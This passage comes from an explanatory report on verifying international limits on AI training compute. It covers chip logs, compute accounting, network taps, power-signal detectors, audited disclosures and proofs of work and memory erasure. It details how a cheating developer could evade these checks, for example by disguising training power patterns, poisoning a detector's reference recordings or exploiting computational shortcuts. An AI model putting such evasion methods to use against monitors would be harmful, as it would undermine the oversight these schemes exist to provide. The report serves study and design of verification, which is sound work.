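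The security record of commercial chips supports this caution. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024. Chip designers have little reason to delay or slow a product for security. Hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side might also suspect the other's chip designers of helping the Prover. Open designs for the security components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would let both sides look for backdoors, but each would still have to confirm that the finished chips match the design.

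Innocent errors can also look like violations. A million chips would log about 3 million snapshots a month, so even if only one in a million went wrong, the Verifier would find three that no transcript explains. Cankaya warns that a Prover could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, while a Verifier who treated every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The complete logs would help, because a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves over a hundred thousand unexplained snapshots. A Verifier who had seen only 62 chips would find it harder to tell errors from a hidden run.

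The H100 is the chip whose features Ansari describes in most detail:

| What the scheme needs | What the H100 offers |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Checks signed firmware when it starts |
| Attestation | Keys built in at manufacture, and signed reports that a separate processor verifies |
| Confidential Computing | Available, but reportedly not for work spread over several GPUs |
| Snapshots of the weights at random moments | No known implementation |
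| Resistance to a state with physical access | Well short of what a treaty would need |

The single-GPU limit comes from an earlier source, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested lifting it in the next generation, so newer chips may not have it. But even full Confidential Computing would not log any weights. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them after another four years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years.

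Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found it in seven of eight proposals for international agreements, whereas only four include cryptographic proofs of training. Without trustworthy logs, though, an inspector can confirm that a chip is present but not what it did last month. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, states that do not trust any form of chip monitoring could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to verify, but the states would lose all the economic benefits of running AI models on those chips.

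### Chips and runs outside the scheme

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knows of no simple way to distinguish that work from training on the chip itself. Some chips would therefore need an exemption from logging. Schools and small research projects might also need one, because logging would be too burdensome. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor, and the Verifier would have to press for a larger share over time.

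In the example with 1 million H100s, exempting even 1% would leave 10,000 chips without logs. At 35% of peak speed, those chips could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for a hidden run above California's threshold.

Older chips cause a similar problem. When Shavit wrote in 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade or even find these chips. Developers can also train on consumer graphics cards, although the slow connections between them make large runs inefficient. Because of this unmonitored hardware, the scheme cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size.

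The scheme also deliberately exempts small runs, because policing them would mean monitoring personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. This exemption is reasonable for a rule about individual models, but a developer could do a great deal of research in small runs without breaking such a rule. Enforcing a limit on total compute would require adding up these small runs. The complete logs could help, because at one snapshot every ten days, each snapshot represents ten chip-days on average, or at most 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP on an H100. The Verifier could multiply this figure by the number of snapshots that came from training to estimate the total, without detecting each experiment separately. Inspections would then serve to check that the logs were accurate and complete.

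These calculations apply only to chips on the Verifier's list. In Equation 1, C is the number of chips the Verifier can choose from, so an unlisted chip has no chance of being selected. If a Prover trains a model entirely on unlisted chips, the Verifier could inspect every listed chip and find nothing wrong.

The possibility of unlisted chips can greatly reduce the Verifier's confidence that there was no hidden run. Suppose the Verifier starts with a 20% suspicion of a hidden run and inspects enough listed chips to have a 90% chance of detecting one that used them. If it finds nothing and the list is complete, its suspicion should fall to 2.4%. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a hidden run would use unlisted chips, the overall chance of detection is only 63%, and its suspicion should fall only to 8.5%. More inspections of listed chips could not bring it below about 7%.

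## Accounting for all the computing in a declared data center

No chip yet keeps the logs that Shavit's design needs. Until one does, a Verifier can use compute accounting to look for hidden runs at a known site. It estimates from the chips' capacity how much computing the site could have done in a given period, subtracts the declared work it has verified, and investigates the remainder. This is one way to meet subgoal 2A, which is to show that known clusters have no undeclared uses.

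Proofs of training alone set no upper limit on a developer's unproved computing, but compute accounting can set one for a declared data center. If the data center has capacity K and the developer has accounted for P of it with proofs, at most K − P is left for a hidden run at that site.

### From capacity to an unexplained remainder

The capacity of a cluster is

K = n × a × t × u

Here n is the number of chips, a is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, t is the time in seconds, and u is the utilization, the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend time waiting for data or for one another.

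Take a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, like an H100. At 40% utilization over 90 days, it can do

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × (90 × 86,400) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the Prover proves a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Verifier confirms that inference for customers took another 10²⁶. That leaves about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the data center's computing unaccounted for, or four-fifths of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

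A hidden run could explain this remainder, but so could broken chips, failed jobs or a poor estimate of utilization. The cluster could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, so each percentage point of utilization is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips could have reached 45%, the Verifier has another 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to explain, which is more than the original remainder. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given workload and cluster among the open research problems.

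The Prover knows its own machines better than the Verifier does, and it has a reason to understate what they can do. If it reports 30% utilization for a training run that actually reached 40%, the run needed only three-quarters of the declared chip time, and the Prover can use the rest for something else.

Repeated operations cause a different error. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate values of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This second forward pass takes another 2 × N × D operations, which raises the total from 6 × N × D to 8 × N × D. A Verifier who used the 6 × N × D rule of thumb would be unable to explain a quarter of an honest Prover's operations.

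Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP avoids part of the problem. The Verifier can re-run a random sample of the declared work on the same kind of chip and time it. If a segment declared to take ten minutes finishes in eight, a fifth of the declared time is unexplained. Even a perfect proof of training can't replace this measurement, because it shows how many operations the run required but not how long the chips spent on them. A Prover could still submit slow code for the test and use a faster version for the real work, so the Verifier also has to judge whether the code is reasonably efficient.

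Between rival states, even the chip's peak speed may be in doubt, because a chip designer who sides with the Prover could understate it in the published specifications. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a chip's circuits to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle and then measuring its clock speed.

Electricity and data are easier to measure than computing, but neither is a good substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that one operation on an Nvidia A100 chip used from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. The same amount of electricity is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing. As for data, Baker and colleagues point out that a cluster can generate its own training data, and that a Prover can disguise a finished model as harmless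 output. A link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would transmit the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, in 20 seconds. Chip time is harder to disguise, since every run uses some and nobody can save it for later.

Accounting also makes false transcripts harder to produce. Shavit worried about a Prover willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the training run. If the Verifier can account for nearly all of the Prover's chips, the Prover has little compute left for forgery. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier might then assume a forger had no more compute than the declared work would have taken.

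### Recording the traffic between chips

To subtract declared work, the Verifier has to confirm that the work ran on these chips at the stated time. A network tap can help by copying the data that passes along a cable.

Placing the taps requires a compromise. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but those connections are proprietary and carry terabytes per second, and a chip's memory sits in the same package as the chip. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and follow more open standards, but they carry less of the information the Verifier wants. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing all the traffic from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to sample the traffic or process it as it passes.

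In Cankaya's design, the taps hash what they capture and send only signed hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data. Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover loads the matching data into an isolated on-site system. That system re-runs the work and reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The records should identify every forward pass and tie it to particular hardware at a particular time.

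Random checks work well here, provided the Verifier can recognize an undeclared record. If a hidden run produced 1% of the records, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 0.004% of the time. A Prover could disconnect a tap instead, but the Verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

Recognizing an undeclared record is the hard part. The taps capture fragments of input and output, along with kernels, the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. From these, the Verifier has to establish that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. It could predict what the traffic should contain and compare that with what the taps captured, or try to reconstruct the original program from the kernels, but Baker and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved. The Verifier also needs inspections, barriers or sensors to make sure that the chips are not exchanging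 data by a route without a tap.

One objection is that training doesn't repeat exactly, because small rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. A Verifier who tolerates these differences gives a dishonest Prover some leeway, but one who requires exact matches will accuse honest developers. Taps partly solve this by letting the Verifier re-run a single kernel from its recorded inputs instead of a long stretch of training, so rounding errors have little time to grow. Perfect proofs would remove the problem for declared training runs, but the Verifier would still need to tie each run to the chips that performed it.

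Proofs of inference are getting closer to practical use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a committed model produced a given response, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. A proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating the response, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is far too much to prove every response, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing used for inference. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

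Cankaya has since called the July 2026 version of the design outdated, partly because zero-knowledge proofs now look usable sooner than expected. They could replace the isolated computer system, which is cumbersome to secure. Cankaya also sees promise in less invasive ways of capturing evidence than taps.

Proofs of inference can still mislead a Verifier who is counting capacity. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs using little computing. If declared inference takes less computing than it appears to, the Prover can use the difference for other work.

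### Keeping the Prover's secrets

Developers have good reason to be wary of taps. The traffic in a data center includes customers' conversations and training data, and the party asking to copy it may be a rival state.

Cankaya's main safeguard is that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. A malicious Verifier could still build a tap that sends stolen data in place of hashes, so the Prover receives a copy of everything the tap transmits and recomputes the hashes to check them. Other sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals that might carry data out of the building. Inspectors would work in teams whose members have different backgrounds and could watch one another.

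Neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other, because several simple devices from different suppliers would compute each hash, and a discrepancy would expose a faulty or compromised one. This is a sensible design for the taps, which do only one job. The system that re-runs the Prover's work is more exposed because it needs powerful, programmable hardware and handles the secrets in readable form. Cankaya acknowledges this larger attack surface and proposes several layers of protection.

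### How tightly a power meter limits hidden computing

A meter on the power cable reveals much less about the Prover's business, and the Prover's software cannot alter the reading. Every operation uses energy, so total energy sets some limit on total computing. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight that limit is when the Prover tries to cheat.

The Verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced. A cheat can therefore do the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Two things limit how much hidden work it can do, as a share of the machine's peak capacity for declared work:

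- Energy: (h × (r₁ − r₀) + e) / r₂
- Chip time: (1 − h) × g

The declared work uses a share h of peak capacity. Each declared operation uses an amount of energy between r₀ and r₁, and each hidden operation uses at least r₂. Uncertainty about idle power adds e, and the chip runs g times faster in the number format of the hidden work.

On the A100, declared work in 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work in 8-bit integers used as little as 0.51 and could run twice as fast. The uncertainty about idle power was worth about 0.13 picojoules per operation. More declared work gives the Prover more energy to hide behind but leaves it less chip time, and the two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

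- Energy: (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16
- Chip time: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could have done with 16-bit numbers. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations are faster than 16-bit ones. A hidden training run might not be able to use 8-bit integers throughout, and with 16-bit numbers the limit drops to 66%.

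Both figures are upper bounds that assume every uncertainty favors the Prover at once, which may not be possible on a real machine. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and hid at least 41%. A total energy reading is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that no work was hidden.

Energy metering becomes far more useful when the Verifier can re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed, because this narrows the range of energy that honest work could have used. With the tightest set of restrictions, the bound falls to 5.9%. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a meter cannot confirm. Proofs of training or re-running could confirm it, so the bound requires both a proof and a physical measurement.

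### Recognizing training by its power signal

A meter can also help the Verifier identify the kind of work. In each step of a large training run, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with it.

The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts as chips heat up or networks slow down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency loses track of it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, borrowed a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases, using a meter that took only two readings a second.

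They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, and the best version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. The disguise made the model learn less from each step, although it did not slow the chips down, so in small experiments the Prover needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

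These results come from a mathematical model of a data center's power use, not from measurements at a real one. The detector also responds to anything with a regular cycle, whether or not it is training. A reinforcement-learning run that spends most of its time generating text may lack a regular cycle for much of the day.

Sensors attached to individual chips pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which depends on memory speed and draws less power than the calculations around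 it.

Detection was weakest against a disguise that mixes occasional low-rank updates into ordinary inference. A classifier trained on other disguises caught it in 48–88% of recordings. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Such a detailed signal could also expose secrets, since other researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from the physical emissions of chips. But the classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so the Verifier could install a slower sensor.

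### Comparing the signal with declared work

A classifier needs examples of training, including the disguises that a Prover might use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a detector that was trained only on examples of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else.

The experiment used a single H200 and a small model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained, answered requests or sat idle. Some recordings disguised the training, for example by alternating it with inference, running both at once, making its timing irregular or lowering the power limit. The detector classified the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in each of the five ways tested.

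Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of the last five windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of these episodes as detected because an alarm was already active when they started. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

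The chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours, so that last figure is less impressive than it sounds. The detector raised no false alarms during the 29 minutes of inference, but a test that short is consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, and the test left out the one that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

The greater danger is a bad reference recording. A detector that had never been exposed to idle time raised an alarm for 99.97% of it, which a Verifier would notice at once. Other mistakes were harder to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to establish what was normal, but included it in those used to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It raised no false alarms either, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

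A Prover could cause such a failure on purpose by training secretly while the Verifier makes the reference recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work in the threshold recordings was enough to hide one kind of disguised run completely. Kimpson recommends that the Verifier supervise the recordings and later test the detector with known training. That training has to resemble the best-disguised runs, because the corrupted detector still recognized more than 99% of ordinary training.

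### False alarms in a large cluster

At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

The Verifier could instead wait for many chips to raise alarms together. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days needs about 3,200 chips at 40% utilization. At the upper end of its statistical range, Kimpson's detector gives false alarms about 0.1% of the time a chip is idle. At that rate, about 100 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, so a run on 3,200 chips would stand out clearly.

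This only works if the false alarms are independent, and a change to the declared work could set off every detector at once. Reading prompts is an ordinary part of inference, but when Kimpson left it out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged every window in which the model read a prompt. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would have to record each kind of work in advance.

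An alarm also does not prove that anyone trained a model. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors investigate but do not treat as a violation. Cankaya similarly wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end with a finding of either error or bad faith. A Prover might fear that a Verifier would provoke alarms to learn its secrets, so the agreement would have to limit how much each step reveals.

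### Audited company disclosures

Companies could use their own records to start accounting for compute before anyone installs sensors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the computing they can observe matches the report and that there is no other computing.

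Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips depends on accounting for all the computing in a data center, even if the rule does not mention compute. For example, if a company promises to wait three months before using a new model internally, auditors have to know that none of its machines is running that model. Delaying only training runs would also let better algorithms accumulate, and a company could use them all at once when the delay ended.

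*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the reports could work. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, user, time, and the model or code involved. AI systems and people then sort the jobs by whether the work could improve AI capabilities. Because companies own several kinds of chip, they convert their compute to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The company might issue a report every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not advance capabilities.

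Their example of a company under no restrictions looks like this:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

Under a slowdown, the capabilities share would fall to 20% and the share for customers would rise to 51%.

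Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. The attacks that worry them most include using computing outside the company's records and classifying capabilities research as something else. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. They also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have legal consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports.

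The 6% figure is a forecast for a proposed system, not a measured error rate, and it depends partly on judgments about what counts as capabilities research. Proofs of training would help little with those judgments, though they could reduce disputes about how large the declared runs were.

### What an error of 6% amounts to

For the cluster of 100,000 chips, 6% of the computing done in 90 days is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or what 6,000 of the chips do in that time. This is nearly twice the EU's threshold and half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The next table compares this amount with the power measurements, assuming that the A100 results also hold for this cluster. The A100 results are shares of peak capacity, which is 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for this cluster over 90 days, rather than of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the chips do in practice.

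| Evidence | Possible hidden share | Amount in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, upper bound | 116% of peak capacity | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Power meter alone, schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed | At least 41% of peak capacity | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Power meter with re-running and the tightest restrictions, upper bound | 5.9% of peak capacity | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Audited disclosures, as Dean and Larsen estimate | 6% of computing used | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

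The last two percentages are close by coincidence. The power figures also include operations in fast, low-precision formats, so a real training run would probably get less computing from the same margin.

The same percentage error can hide more computing as a company adds chips. With a million chips, 6% is 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶. A company with the original 100,000 chips could also reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 months by hiding the same share in every period. And if training efficiency improves sixfold in a year, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP will then be enough for training that now takes about 1.1 × 10²⁶.

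A hidden run might not be able to use the whole margin. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working together for weeks, while the unexplained time may consist of idle minutes scattered across many buildings. Small experiments and text generation for reinforcement learning fit into such gaps much more easily. The Verifier could fill the spare capacity with cryptographic challenges to leave less of it for hidden work.

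Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough between rival states, because the split between training and inference reveals little about what a Prover is doing. Cankaya therefore wants a record of every forward pass. For companies that publish very little, an audited total with a 6% error would still be a large improvement.

### Whether to verify only inference at first

Verification researchers disagreed in 2026 about how ambitious a first agreement should be. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two aims. Inference-only verification would establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification would let some training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

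The reasons for starting with inference are mostly practical. If all training at a site is forbidden, the Verifier doesn't have to measure how much took place or decide whether its purpose was allowed. The permitted models do not change, and the Verifier can re-run any response without repeating thousands of earlier steps. A short list of permitted work also suits a detector like Kimpson's, which has to learn everything that is normal. Some of this effort would carry over to training later. In Cankaya's view, the hardest violation to catch is the use of a permitted model for a prohibited purpose, and a system that could catch it would also catch hidden training.

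*AI 2040*, a plan that Lui cites, would start with inference and add verified training later. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that simple measures might make training infeasible while inference continues. The Verifier could recompute the responses that leave a data center, which would make it hard for a Prover to smuggle out other data disguised as responses. The article's guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that got around such measures, unless AI sped up the research. Another proposed measure, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, seems further from practical use. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping a single rack took about a day.

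David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, adds an economic argument in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen to serve customers, making an agreement less costly and therefore more likely.

Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. If inspectors can verify only inference, an agreement has to forbid all training at the monitored sites, including fine-tuning that makes a model safer. Some governments and companies that would accept a cap on training might refuse a complete ban. If the parties later want to relax the ban and nobody has developed a way to verify training, they will have to either keep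 the ban or trust one another.

Inference and training also overlap. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, where the developer keeps one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes 20 of every 26 FLOP. A Prover could generate them at a monitored data center, disguised as work for customers, and would need hidden chips for only the remaining 23% of the computation. Recomputing the responses would not reveal this, because they would be genuine outputs of a permitted model. The Verifier would have to find out who received them and for what purpose. Permitted models could also keep designing better algorithms, adding to the backlog that worries Lifland.

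Inference-only verification is probably the better first step if governments want a complete pause soon, because the technology is still immature and this approach requires less of it. It cannot enforce a cap that allows some training, as most proposals to limit total training compute would. Both approaches require accounting for every chip at the site, because Lui's definition of inference-only verification also includes measures against undeclared computing.

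## Cryptographic challenges that use up spare capacity

Compute accounting leaves some chip time unexplained, and in Dean and Larsen's example 7% of a company's computing capacity sat idle. A Verifier who can't tell what those chips did could keep them busy by sending them problems that take a known amount of computing to solve. If the Verifier knows how much a machine can do, any computing spent on these problems is no longer available for a hidden run. This is the closest cryptography comes to an upper limit on computing, and it covers only machines the Verifier already knows about.

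### Proofs of work

The idea began as a defense against spam. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender should have to solve a small problem for every email. The delay would hardly matter for one letter but would make a million advertisements expensive. They called such a problem a pricing function and set three conditions:

- Solving it takes a moderate amount of computing.
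- Solving many of them costs about as much per problem as solving one.
- Anyone can easily check the answer.

Their simplest example is finding a square root modulo a 1,024-bit prime. The known methods need about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one.

Jakobsson and Juels, in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, later defined a proof of work as a demonstration that a Prover has done a certain amount of computing within a specified interval. By itself, this sets only a minimum on the computing done. To get a maximum for the machine's other work, the Verifier subtracts the proved work from the machine's capacity, as in compute accounting, but here capacity means the most the machine could have done in the interval. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data center operator could then argue that too few unverified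 operations remain for a violation.

Proofs of work suit this subtraction better than proofs of training do, because a training run may have shortcuts that let a Prover overstate its work. Dwork and Naor's second condition is meant to exclude such shortcuts. They warn about one seemingly suitable family of problems in which, after some preparatory computing, each further problem takes much less computation. A Prover who knew such a shortcut could appear fully occupied while doing something else.

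The problem also has to occupy an AI chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. They do over 90% of the computing in frontier AI work, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), and a hashing problem like Bitcoin's would leave them free. The paper therefore proposes a problem made of large matrix multiplications.

To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, the Verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one fails at least half the time, so twenty repetitions miss an error at most once in a million. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 8.8 × 10¹² FLOP, or 9 milliseconds on an H100 at peak speed. Each repetition of the check takes about 1/5,500 as many FLOP.

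The check confirms that the product is correct, but not how the Prover computed it. A Prover who could run Strassen's algorithm efficiently might free about an eighth of the chip's time, which is about twice the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from audited disclosures. The Verifier would have to base the amount of work on the fastest method anyone could be using, and it may not know what that method is.

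Dwork and Naor regretted that solving the computational problems they proposed "serves no useful purpose" beyond deterrence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry* cites recent research on proofs of work that do useful matrix multiplications. But training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a Prover who could choose the matrices might submit its hidden training run as the required work. A Verifier looking for hidden training therefore has to choose the matrices itself, which means the results have no use beyond the check.

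### Filling a chip's memory

A training run also needs memory to hold the model. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) shows how to confirm that a small device, such as a wireless sensor, has kept no malicious code. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory, and the device stores them and sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for anything else. This holds however much computing power the device has.

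Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version with a short reply. The device returns a keyed checksum of the data, and the key is the last piece of data to arrive. The device cannot start the calculation until it has the key, so it has to store everything sent before it. With an ordinary hash, the device could process the data as it arrived, without storing it.

The same method works on an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory:

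1. The Verifier generates 76 gigabytes of random data, different for each chip, and sends it.
2. The chip writes the data to its memory. The other 4 gigabytes hold the drivers and the program that runs the check.
3. The Verifier asks for the contents of 1,000 locations, which it chooses at random only now, and sets a short deadline for each answer.
4. The Verifier compares the answers with its own copy. A chip that had discarded 1% of the data would get all 1,000 right only about 0.004% of the time.
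5. The Verifier subtracts: 80 − 76 leaves at most 4 gigabytes for other data.

Strictly, the limit is about 0.2 gigabytes higher, because 1,000 correct answers give 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of the data is missing.

Four gigabytes of spare memory on a chip can hold the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so one chip could train a model of only around 250 million parameters in that space. But 10,000 such chips have 40 terabytes to spare between them, and training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes for the weights and optimizer state. Leaving only a little memory free on each chip therefore restricts training to small models only if the chips can't pool that memory.

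The limit also applies only while the random data stays in place. The Verifier can keep an idle chip full by repeating the questions at unpredictable times. Or it can use the procedure to wipe the chip, after which the Prover reloads approved software and models. A wipe destroys any hidden weights on the chip, but not copies the Prover has stored elsewhere.

A chip that serves customers can't be full of random numbers. Cankaya suggests that the Verifier could also ask for random pieces of the data the chip is supposed to hold, such as an approved model's weights. This is weaker evidence that the chip has no free space, because real data can often be compressed. Perito and Tsudik report that attackers defeated earlier checks on sensors by compressing the legitimate code and using the space this freed.

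Proofs of space seem to do the same job. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues proposed them in *Proofs of Space* (2013) as an alternative to proofs of work. To use a service, a Prover sets aside a large amount of disk space instead of doing a large amount of computing. The Prover fills the space with values that depend on one another in a complicated network, so anyone who discards many of them needs a long time to rebuild them. The security proof assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, and it needs one further assumption that Dziembowski and colleagues call mild.

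A proof of space shows that the Prover has dedicated some storage, but not that it has none left. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc and colleagues explain why a proof of space makes a poor proof of erasure. The Prover may be a large server, so designers could accept schemes that need considerably more memory than they prove is in use, by a factor that grows logarithmically with the memory size. On a device with fixed memory, the guarantee would then not cover a large part of the memory.

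### What the Verifier has to know already

The figure of 4 gigabytes depends on facts, such as the chip's true capacity, that the chip's answers cannot establish. Nvidia's H200 does about as much arithmetic as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. An H200 disguised as an 80-gigabyte H100 would give the same correct answers and have 65 gigabytes to spare. Perito and Tsudik assume that the memory has a known, fixed size and that nobody has modified the hardware. They note that software checks are in general impossible against a Prover who can modify the hardware. For an AI cluster, inspectors would have to examine the chips and count the memory and disks in the servers around them.

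The chip must also have no help from other machines. If another server stored the random data and supplied pieces on request, the chip's own memory could hold anything. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the Verifier, and suggest jamming its radio to ensure this. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reports that every software-based erasure protocol up to 2019 made an assumption of this kind, and describes it as cumbersome to enforce over wireless connections.

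Newer protocols, including the one by Bursuc and colleagues, time each answer to rule out help from a distant machine. In a data center, the helping machine may be only one rack away. Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds and another server's in 1–2 microseconds. A well-placed timing device should be able to detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. Disconnecting the cables between servers would be a more certain way to rule out help.

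Faster hardware becomes a problem when the chip generates the filler itself. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* calculates that filling the 500 terabytes in a rack over an ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. The firm's engineers therefore send a short seed instead of the full data, and the device computes the filler from it. A dishonest Prover could then keep only the seed and recompute each piece when the Verifier asks for it.

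To prevent this, Amodo Design adapted the protocol by Bursuc and colleagues. Each value is the hash of several earlier values, which are themselves hashes of earlier ones, and the device stores only values that take many steps to rebuild. In the firm's tests, the processor could compute 40,900 hashes within a deadline of one millisecond, but rebuilding a missing value took at least 65,536, so the Prover had to have stored it. Hidden hardware that computed hashes 1.6 times as fast could rebuild the value in time. A shorter deadline or a deeper network of values would prevent that, as long as the Verifier knows roughly how fast the Prover's best hardware is.

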